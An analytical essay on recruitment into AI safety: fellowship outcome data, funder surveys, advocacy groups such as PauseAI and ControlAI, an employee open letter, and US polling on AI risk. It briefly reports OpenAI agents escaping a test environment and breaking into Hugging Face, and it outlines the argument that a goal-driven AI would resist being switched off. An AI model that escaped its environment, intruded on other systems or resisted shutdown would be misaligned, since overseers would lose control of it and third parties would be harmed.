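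About 80% of the people in the dataset still seemed to be working in AI safety. This figure is preliminary because it relied on AI tools to extract the data and on personal judgement about which jobs count. The profiles come from LinkedIn and cover perhaps a third to a half of the fellowships' alumni. For example, the dataset has 218 people from MATS, while MATS itself counted 446. People who have moved to another industry have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn, so they are probably missing more often than people who stayed in the field.

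Clay also asked for help working out what proportion of fellows would have entered AI safety without their fellowship, a figure he called the "Golden Egg". As far as Thomas-Walters can tell, nobody has worked it out.

### Coefficient Giving's surveys

Coefficient Giving started with people who had promising careers and asked what had influenced them. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first survey, which he ran with Claire Zabel in autumn 2020. It covered people working on, or interested in, risks from AI and biological threats, and people helping effective altruism and related communities to grow.

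Advisers in each field recommended whom to invite. Some of these advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, according to Rose's account of its methods. Of the 242 people invited, 217 took part, an unusually high response rate. Each participant received $200, or had it donated to charity, for work that Rose guesses took about three hours.

Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with people of similar abilities and background. They then chose the four factors they felt had increased it most. The 867 answers in Rose's report on what helped and hindered respondents range from particular organisations to "my mom". Roughly half were clearly connected to effective altruism or related ideas and communities. The other half included stable traits, such as an open-minded outlook, which no programme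 could supply.

A later part of the survey named 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, and asked respondents how much each had helped or hindered them. Organisations received 60–70% of the total credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and online forums 10–20%. These shares depend heavily on which answers the survey offers. On a measure that also allowed for conversations with particular people, those people received about 30% and organisations' share fell to about 40%. Four university groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received about half of the credit given to groups of any kind.

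The second survey was the one from 2023 in which university groups came first. Bergal reports that 60% of the 329 respondents listed, among their four main influences, at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, which had started less than two years before, and five named BlueDot's online course. So this survey provides a lot of evidence about university groups and 80,000 Hours but very little about the research fellowships that now receive much of the money.

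The surveys have an obvious problem, because the funder was questioning people its grantees had helped and found some of them through those same grantees. The respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of programmes the foundation funds. In 2020 they weren't anonymous to the foundation, and some may have hoped for a grant or a job there. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore the foundation's own high score. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the 2023 data.

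The choice of sample can greatly change the result. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% called it the most influential of the effective altruism resources they had used. In Coefficient Giving's survey a year later, 20% listed 80,000 Hours among their top four influences of any kind. The surveys had different questions as well as different respondents, and people who answer an organisation's user survey have usually benefited from its work.

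Both of Coefficient Giving's surveys leave out nearly everyone who attended a programme and then did something else. Rose says the 2020 data are mainly about success stories. Suppose 1,000 students attend an AI safety group, 3,000 similar students don't, and 5% of each enter the field. That makes 50 people from the group and 150 others. A survey of these 200 people would find that a quarter had been in the group, even though the group had no effect. Some of the 50 might sincerely name it as an influence, because they first discussed the subject there.

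The surveys are still useful because people know things about their own lives that no outside evaluator can observe. Some describe a real choice between careers. Neel Nanda was fairly sure he would go into finance until a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more about AI safety. He nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, then chose a year of AI safety internships instead. Bergal selected the people she quotes, including Nanda, so their accounts don't show how often this happens, but they make it hard to believe that the programmes never change anyone's career.

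### Tests with a comparison group

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with anyone else, whether rejected applicants, a matched group or people chosen at random. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, and one gave the full cost of each outcome. Kairos raised its $50 million after what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people. The before-and-after survey at the University of British Columbia had no comparison group either.

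AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, the assessment estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. If the higher cost corresponds to the lower share, the camp spends about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. A cheap programme can therefore have a low cost per new researcher even if it changes few careers. But the estimate isn't based on a comparison group, and the assessors warned that people who seemed to break into research through the camp may not have needed it.

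Kidd suspects that the camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, whereas richer programmes had no strong reason to. He adds that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, so nobody else can check the analysis, however good it may be. ML4Good responded to Thomas-Walters's audit by publishing its own assessment, with a response rate and full costs, and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

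Rejected applicants are the most convenient comparison group. Someone who just missed a place is probably about as promising as someone who just got one. If many more of those just above the cut-off than just below it are working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the most likely reason. In this method, called regression discontinuity, researchers plot the outcome against the application score and look for a sudden jump at the cut-off. Thomas-Walters notes that most outcomes are visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so researchers don't need to survey applicants. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

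The method assumes that small differences in score mean little, which seems right. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale, once early on and again later. The difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37, and one of the two junior researchers who turned out strongest had seemed below average at first.

MATS already has applicants' scores and has compared people on either side of the cut-off for reaching its mentors, but it looked only at whether mentors then ranked them, not at what they did later. Comparing their careers would be a poor test of the fellowship anyway, because most people who pass the cut-off don't get a place. If passing raises someone's chance of a place by 10 percentage points, and a place raises their chance of an AI safety career by 20 points, the share who go on to such careers will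 differ by only 2 points between the two sides.

The waiting list would provide a much better comparison group. MATS could compare the 63 people on it in summer 2026 with the lowest-ranked people who received an offer. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 80 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. Two cohorts would supply that many. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% would require about 290 people in each group, or five cohorts with waiting lists of the same size. At its current pace, MATS would run five cohorts in less than two years. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters suggests.

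Many people who don't get a place at MATS apply again or join another fellowship, so comparing participants with those on the waiting list would measure how much MATS adds when SPAR, ERA and Pivotal already exist. A funder deciding whether to expand MATS needs to know this, but the comparison would understate what the fellowships achieve together.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the strongest fellows, who are far above the cut-off. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good objected that a bootcamp of 15 people is run mostly for the best three, who may accomplish more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to people near the cut-off. Hobbhahn is a possible counterexample, since he was evidently capable and still credits MATS with Apollo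 Research's existence. Studying applicants near the cut-off can show whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it can't show whether the programme should exist.

A lottery would give the clearest answer. A programme could admit its obvious choices, then fill the remaining places at random from applicants it considers about equally good. Kidd objects that there may be only a few years before AGI, that slightly worse fellows would waste the best mentors' time, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors also volunteer and choose their own fellows. These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but weaker reasons not to draw lots among applicants a mentor says he can't rank. They don't apply to studying past waiting lists, which wouldn't change future cohorts.

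The closest study to such a test that Thomas-Walters found is Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), which surveyed people who had attended effective altruism conferences and a comparison group to see how each changed over time. The conferences had an admissions process, but the study didn't use it to form the groups. Researchers in other fields have used cut-offs to study early-career science grants and a start-up programme, which both select people much as a fellowship does.

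Whoever runs such a study should publish the outcomes it will measure and the method of analysis before looking at the data. Otherwise a programme could run the study privately and release it only if the result was flattering.

### Staff for AI companies

Another objection is that recruiting people into AI safety supplies staff to the companies that build the most powerful systems. A reader replying to Bergal's essay hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new employees for AI companies and called this "a plus not a minus". A commenter on Clay's dataset asked how many former fellows work at these companies, at which ones, and in what roles, and considered this the most important unanswered question.

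MATS's 2024 survey covers only a small part of this question. One respondent, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then removed two people who finished the programme too late and two who answered the survey too late. With the two late answers included, the figure is 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. In the longer version of MATS's report, these three people describe their work. Two mention pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model first learns from very large amounts of data, and one of those two also mentions alignment. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

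These figures don't include most alumni at AI companies, because people on the companies' safety teams generally described their work as alignment. They may also miss people who work on capabilities and don't want to tell an AI safety programme about it. The 2025 survey results have a "frontier lab" column, with values from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. This column can't be read as the share employed by companies like OpenAI, because nobody has defined the heading and most of the same people also count as working at AI safety organisations.

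Recruitment may be part of the purpose of programmes that the companies run themselves. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs* reports that Anthropic hires over 40% of its fellows full-time, though this figure too comes from a machine-written summary. Anthropic says some fellows have helped build safeguards for its models, developed a way to trace some of the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and created models with harmful tendencies in order to study them.

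Defenders reply that safety teams need staff. McAleese counts 85 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which is few for such influential companies. People inside can study unreleased models and change how a company trains them, which outsiders usually can't. Some also train newcomers. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes a former fellow who joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several groups of SPAR and MATS fellows on alignment projects.

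The disagreement is partly about whether safety work at a company makes the world safer. A good safeguard prevents misuse, but it may also let the company release a more powerful model sooner. People in the field still disagree about whether training models on human feedback, which made them both better behaved and more useful, was good for safety overall. Views of particular companies also change. OpenAI scored well in the 2020 survey, in which Rose's team gave more weight to people whose careers it expected to do the most good. OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to say that working there had increased their positive impact. Soon afterwards, a group of them left and founded Anthropic.

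Among the 2024 respondents, people doing alignment work outnumbered people working on capabilities by about 19 to 1, even with the late answers included. This ratio counts placements and doesn't measure how much good or harm each person does, so it is weaker evidence for the programmes than it may seem. Suppose a fellowship adds 20 people to safety work and leads 4 others into capabilities work they would not otherwise have done. The 4 would cancel the whole benefit if each did only five times as much harm as an average safety researcher does good.

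A former fellow who joins Anthropic's pretraining team speeds up AI very little if the company could have hired an equally good engineer instead. Defenders of the programmes can fairly make this argument, but they then have to ask whether Anthropic could have filled its safety posts just as easily.

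## Advocacy groups and the recruitment of volunteers

Campaign groups want people who will press governments and companies to change their policies, so they can be far less selective than fellowships like MATS. PauseAI, a network that wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, welcomes nearly anyone who will stay nonviolent and obey the law. Volunteers don't need to know any machine learning, because legislators listen to constituents and marches need many people.

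Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose open letter two months earlier had inspired the group's name. By October 2026 PauseAI had groups in 17 countries, according to *Pull the plug*, a news report in Formosa Deportiva. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits that report's figures to the Guardian.

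### A volunteer's path through PauseAI

PauseAI sorts its requests by how long they take. Someone with five minutes can share a post, and someone with an hour can write letters or hand out flyers. Five hours is enough for a protest or a meeting with a politician, and people with five days a week can help plan strategy.

PauseAI's guide for local organisers recommends inviting people personally to a specific event, such as a welcome meeting at the library the next evening, because the best volunteers are often people the organiser already knows and because a recruit should have something to do immediately. When someone signs up online instead, an automated message alerts PauseAI's onboarding team, and someone invites the recruit to a one-to-one call.

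The organiser then meets the new volunteer alone to learn why she came and what she likes doing, and suggests a role. She might write to newspapers, plan events or speak at other local groups' meetings. At first she may only attend a talk that ends with everyone writing a letter to a legislator. Later she joins other constituents in a meeting with their MP and helps arrange transport to a national march. After a few months she could host the fortnightly welcome calls, which takes two to five hours a week, and start recruiting others. Running a group takes longer. *Local Group Leader*, an advertisement for PauseAI US, a separate organisation active in 20 American cities, asks for 5 to 15 hours a week.

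Many volunteers drift away. PauseAI's guide says some lose motivation, some dislike the tasks and some find that volunteering doesn't suit them. It advises organisers to hold social events, give people work they enjoy and a say in decisions, and keep recruiting to replace those who leave.

The groups also lose people by responding slowly. *Best way to start a local group* is by someone who applied to found a chapter and had heard nothing for more than a month. The applicant realised after applying that the application had gone to PauseAI US, not PauseAI. The applicant felt motivated but thought this energy was "mostly being wasted", and set up a coffee meeting independently.

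Slow replies probably became more of a problem in 2026, as sign-ups rose after frightening news. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A half-hour call with each of those 681 people would take about 340 hours in total. Onboarding volunteers give two to five hours a week, so PauseAI would need between 68 and 170 of them to call everyone within a week.

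### What PauseAI UK has achieved

The British group has published the fullest account of its own work. *One year of PauseAI UK*, by the group's main organiser, puts the group's total costs at about £100,000 a year, roughly what MATS spends on stipends and computing for three fellows. PauseAI Global, the international body, had agreed to fund the group only until the end of June 2026. When a reader asked about fundraising, the organiser had raised about £5,000. The group evidently found more money, because it was still holding marches that autumn.

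PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people before its organiser began working on the group nearly full-time. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. PauseAI UK calls this the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. It organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms, and says that each group supplied about half of the marchers.

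PauseAI UK estimates very roughly that attendance at its protests doubles every seven months. One of its two scenarios for success ends with a million people marching in Westminster. Growing from 300 to a million at that rate would take

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 300) × 7 months ≈ 11.7 × 7 ≈ 82 months,

or until the end of 2032. PauseAI UK doesn't expect to get there by steady growth. It assumes that a serious but survivable AI disaster will alarm millions of people at once, and that a group with organisers already in place can then bring them onto the streets. The surge in sign-ups after Coxon's resignation gives this idea some support, though filling in a form takes much less effort than travelling to a march.

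It isn't clear whether the growth has continued. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds of people joined another PauseAI UK march in autumn 2026. If the trend had held, 600 to 750 people would have marched, but "hundreds" could also mean 300 again.

### Who joins and who stays

Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) is a classic study of why some people act on a commitment and others don't. In 1964, the Freedom Summer project sent volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. The work was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered that June. McAdam used the original application forms to compare 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew after being accepted.

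The two groups expressed about the same support for the cause. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. McAdam could trace these ties because the form asked applicants to list people who would want news of their summer.

PauseAI's advice to recruit friends first fits this finding, as does Josh's disappointment at the University of British Columbia, where he had expected strong arguments to be enough to redirect students' careers. But McAdam studied people who had already applied, so his comparison is better evidence about who follows through than about who becomes interested. Ties to other activists may also be partly a sign of commitment, since keen activists make activist friends. And friends may matter less for handing out flyers for an hour, which is much safer than spending a summer in Mississippi.

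PauseAI UK says that a large share of its members had never done any grassroots campaigning. It considers this an advantage because such people interest journalists and appeal to the politically inactive majority. But McAdam's results suggest that people new to activism are also more likely to withdraw when a request becomes demanding. Small early requests may help by giving them some experience and a few friends in the group, or may just reveal who was keen from the start. PauseAI could test this the next time it has too many sign-ups to call, by choosing at random whom to call first and checking who is still active three months later.

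Advocacy groups can recruit experienced volunteers from other movements. PauseAI's guide suggests approaching climate groups, whose members already think about threats to civilisation, as well as labour organisations. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) lists PauseAI and Pull the Plug among the groups its supporters might join. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and some came from Extinction Rebellion or Just Stop Oil, which blocked roads to protest against new oil and gas projects.

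Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull the Plug after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning. She had never taken direct action before she went with three others, including a former climate protester, to disrupt a technology industry dinner in London. While two of them unfurled a banner, she filmed, which exposed her less than holding it would have.

### ControlAI, Encode and Stop AI

ControlAI mainly recruits legislators. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture and the most professional of the campaign groups, and notes that it holds no demonstrations. Since November 2024 its staff have been briefing British parliamentarians on the risk of extinction and asking them to support a public statement. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and that more than 100 British lawmakers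 support the campaign. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, reports that it had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers by March 2026, along with more than 90 American congressional offices. All these figures are self-reported, although ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, which anyone can check.

Members of the public play a smaller part. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts its mailing list at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which led directly to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. They account for less than a tenth of ControlAI's supporters in the British parliament. The estimate leaves out any lawmaker who agreed to a meeting partly because constituents had written. Even so, a few employees seem to have won much more support by meeting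 lawmakers than thousands of subscribers did by emailing them.

ControlAI's requests to lawmakers also grow. After signing, a lawmaker can speak in a debate, and ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. Kamal Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, is leading the campaign there. Another Labour politician, Alex Sobel, went further and introduced a bill against superintelligent AI that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law. Signing takes lawmakers little effort, so ControlAI's numbers are better evidence that it can reach lawmakers than that they would vote for its proposals.

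Encode recruits through schools and universities. Sneha Revanur started it in July 2020, while in high school. Encode's *Our Chapters* claims 1,300 student members in more than 40 American states and 30 countries, which averages fewer than 19 students per state or country. Students can use a form to volunteer with an existing chapter, or they can found a new one. The Californian chapter helped hold a conference on AI start-ups at Berkeley.

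Encode also has professional lobbyists. It says that Sunny Gandhi, one of its leaders, led successful efforts to defeat federal provisions that would have undermined state laws on AI safety. Many others opposed those provisions, and it is hard to tell how much difference Encode made or whether the students contributed. The chapters might still be valuable as training. A 16-year-old who learns to lobby a state legislator could spend decades in AI policy, which makes Encode's chapters more like the university groups than like PauseAI.

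Stop AI asks the most of its members. It wants a permanent international ban on AI development and uses nonviolent lawbreaking to get attention. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, says she expelled them because they wanted to break the law.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, stood trial in 2026. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, but the jury convicted her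 on all four charges. The judge dismissed one charge on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

About 20 people came to the rally where she announced her sentence. According to Gazetteer SF, Stop AI has struggled to gain support in San Francisco despite growing public concern about AI. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to the city's legislators. She and Reichstadter both fit McAdam's pattern, since she had been a labour organiser and he had once climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the loss of abortion rights. A group that needs experienced activists will probably stay small.

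### Inside institutions or outside them

ControlAI and PauseAI UK disagree about what keeps politicians from acting. ControlAI's briefings make most sense if many lawmakers would act once somebody explained the danger. PauseAI UK thinks industry lobbying will defeat such briefings unless large numbers of voters demand action. Each group may be right about a different stage. Lawmakers need to know about the problem before they can respond sensibly to pressure, but once they understand it, they may still need pressure to prioritize it over many other issues.

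More broadly, the groups disagree about how close to stay to AI companies and to the field's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Transformer notes that ControlAI's strategy devotes more than 500 words to criticising Coefficient Giving. Stop AI has been much ruder, and one of its protesters took the stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted a speaker who chairs a trust that helps to govern Anthropic.

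Campaigners who prefer to work outside institutions worry that people who depend on companies for jobs and access will water down their demands. PauseAI UK is glad to have its main demand in its name because that makes the demand harder to water down. People who work inside institutions can reply that they have information and influence that protesters lack, and that they would lose both if they were associated with angry outsiders. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks.

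PauseAI UK's best evidence that outside pressure works is a case involving Google DeepMind. The company hadn't given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter of complaint signed by 63 politicians, and a couple of months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but *Time* magazine had also reported the lapse, and staff at the institute or DeepMind may have been arguing for access anyway. Even by PauseAI UK's account, the pressure came through members of parliament, so the campaign needed allies inside an institution.

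*Go Mobilize*, an earlier essay on the protests against genetically modified crops, found that small AI protests were getting a lot of press coverage for their size, but that their main weakness was a lack of political allies. ControlAI and PauseAI have since reduced that weakness, at least in Britain.

Some people also move between AI safety research and advocacy. Joseph Miller suspended his doctoral studies at Oxford, where he worked on AI safety, to run PauseAI UK. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* quotes a MATS fellow who joined a march in San Francisco. She thought demonstrations alone might not be enough but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

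### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's most confrontational groups on support for its moderate ones. It could raise or lower that support. A blockade might make a petition look reasonable, or it might make everyone connected with the cause look dangerous.

*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024) reports on surveys of about 1,400 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more.

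The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could have changed both answers. For example, a growing interest in climate change that week might have led someone to notice Just Stop Oil and warm to Friends of the Earth. Experiments make a causal effect more plausible. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), people read about a movement with a radical and a moderate group. When the radical group used extreme tactics, readers saw the moderate one as less radical and supported it more.

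These results may not apply to AI. The effect depends on people seeing a contrast between the groups. Friends of the Earth was decades old and well known in 2022, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI are new and have names that are easy to confuse. Most of the British public had also accepted that climate change was real before anyone blocked the M25. Many people are only now meeting the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and may first hear of it when protesters lock a door. Stop AI's actions have also been small, and a protest that few people notice can't shift opinion much in either direction.

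Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke "an immune response" from society and let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. He gives no data for this prediction, and he has an interest in keeping his group's reputation separate from that of groups that take direct action. A survey like Ostarek's, conducted before and after one of Pull the Plug's larger actions, would be better evidence.

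Ostarek's study doesn't cover violence, which is a different matter from a blockade. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats from someone with links to Stop AI. The group said a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It also said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence, according to PauseAI. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told it would, and stopped posting there.

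Open recruitment makes incidents like this hard to prevent. Elmore says that PauseAI vets its volunteers and that the suspect never had any official role, but anyone can join a public chat server. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring their concerns makes violence at the margins more likely. One of Stop AI's leaders said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". If Lubrano and the Stop AI leader are right, a group that welcomes angry people and gives them nonviolent work such as writing letters may prevent some attacks, though there is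 no way to count how many.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that evening, all from companies building frontier models. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. McAleese counted about as many people in the whole AI safety field, although many of the signatories presumably don't work on safety.

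A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Employees face a smaller version of this problem. Someone who privately worries about the pace of development may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of names shows them that others share the worry.

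The organisers of an earlier letter, on military uses of AI, had explained this purpose openly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

As a way of recruiting people, the July letter resembles the first step a volunteer takes in PauseAI. Signing takes a few minutes and does not commit anyone to leaving a job or refusing a task. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gives a count of 1,273 two days after the launch, only 12% more than at launch. The organisers probably collected most of the names privately before then. McAdam's results would suggest that colleagues are well placed to persuade each other.

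The signatories would probably risk less than the number of signatures suggests. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi shows that senior executives signed alongside their staff and that OpenAI as a company endorsed the aim, so few employees had to defy an employer. The statement also called for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown, so someone who wants to go faster for now can accept it. A harder request, such as asking them to refuse to work on a model that had failed a safety test, would show how many are prepared to act.

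Coxon's resignation suggests how many volunteers one insider might attract by making a greater personal sacrifice. PauseAI's sign-ups that week were nearly seven times the level they had reached after the Hugging Face attack. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so some of the new volunteers may have come because of those.

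## Reaching the general public

Campaigners want voters to support limits on AI and to care enough to act on that view. They may fail because people haven't heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, don't understand it, don't believe it, or believe it but care more about other issues. Advertising can introduce people to the argument, but it does little to change the priorities of those who already accept it and still vote on issues like the price of groceries.

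### Hearing and understanding the argument

Lack of exposure no longer looks like the main obstacle to reaching the public in the United States. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, so the true share may be lower.

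Understanding is harder to measure, because pollsters usually ask people whether they worry, not how they think the harm would happen. The argument starts with companies training AI systems to pursue goals without being sure which goals the systems have learned. A system that plans ahead has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't hate them, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. If it is much more capable than the people in charge of it, it may succeed.

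Many people picture something different from what AI safety researchers describe. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up "Terminator" when a reporter asked him about AI and summarised it as a film in which robots came back and killed everybody. His main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. A poll would count his concern about human control the same as that of someone who had followed every step of the researchers' argument.

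The field's vocabulary makes the public harder to reach. Most people associate "alignment" with car wheels, and outsiders don't know what "frontier model" means. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could also point to Hiroshima, whereas people who warn about AI are describing an event that nobody has seen. Misuse is much easier to imagine, because people already know that criminals adopt new tools. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use them to harm others.

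### How many people believe it

The share of Americans who seem to believe that AI threatens humanity depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but horrifying can be concerned about it without rating the risk as high.

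A Politico poll helps reconcile the two results because it offered graded answers. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 37% saw at least a significant risk and 63% at least a moderate one. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 62% of registered voters agreed that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind.

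| Answer | Share | Poll, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, 2,064 adults, 13–15 September |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, adults, October |
| At least a significant risk of destroying humanity | 37% | Politico, as above |
| Could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% | Reuters/Ipsos, 3,526 voters, to 5 October |
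| At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | Politico, as above |
| Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, released 30 September |

The polls agree with one another more than their headlines do. About a third of Americans see a serious risk, and about another quarter see a smaller one. Headlines often combine these two groups. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes what appears to be the Politico poll as two-thirds of respondents warning of "moderate risk", although only 26% chose that answer and the rest of the two-thirds chose a stronger one.

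Questions about policy vary in the same way. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May which regulations should have priority, and 80% chose protecting the public over promoting innovation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September, 73% said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world. But respondents to both polls had to choose one goal, and many people want both. Most respondents to the CBS News poll in September thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down.

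Support falls as proposals become more drastic. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Among people with an opinion, 81% favoured a slowdown and 61% a pause. Very few people in the CBS News poll wanted to stop AI completely, which suggests little support for the permanent ban that Stop AI wants.

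Support for regulation in general is broad. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early October 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Even among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. None of these questions mentions what regulation would cost, so the figures probably overstate support for any particular bill.

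### Suspicion of the people giving the warning

Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who sell it. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that AI could become too dangerous to control, he is also saying that his company's product is extremely powerful. A sceptic may take this as an advertisement, or as a request for rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

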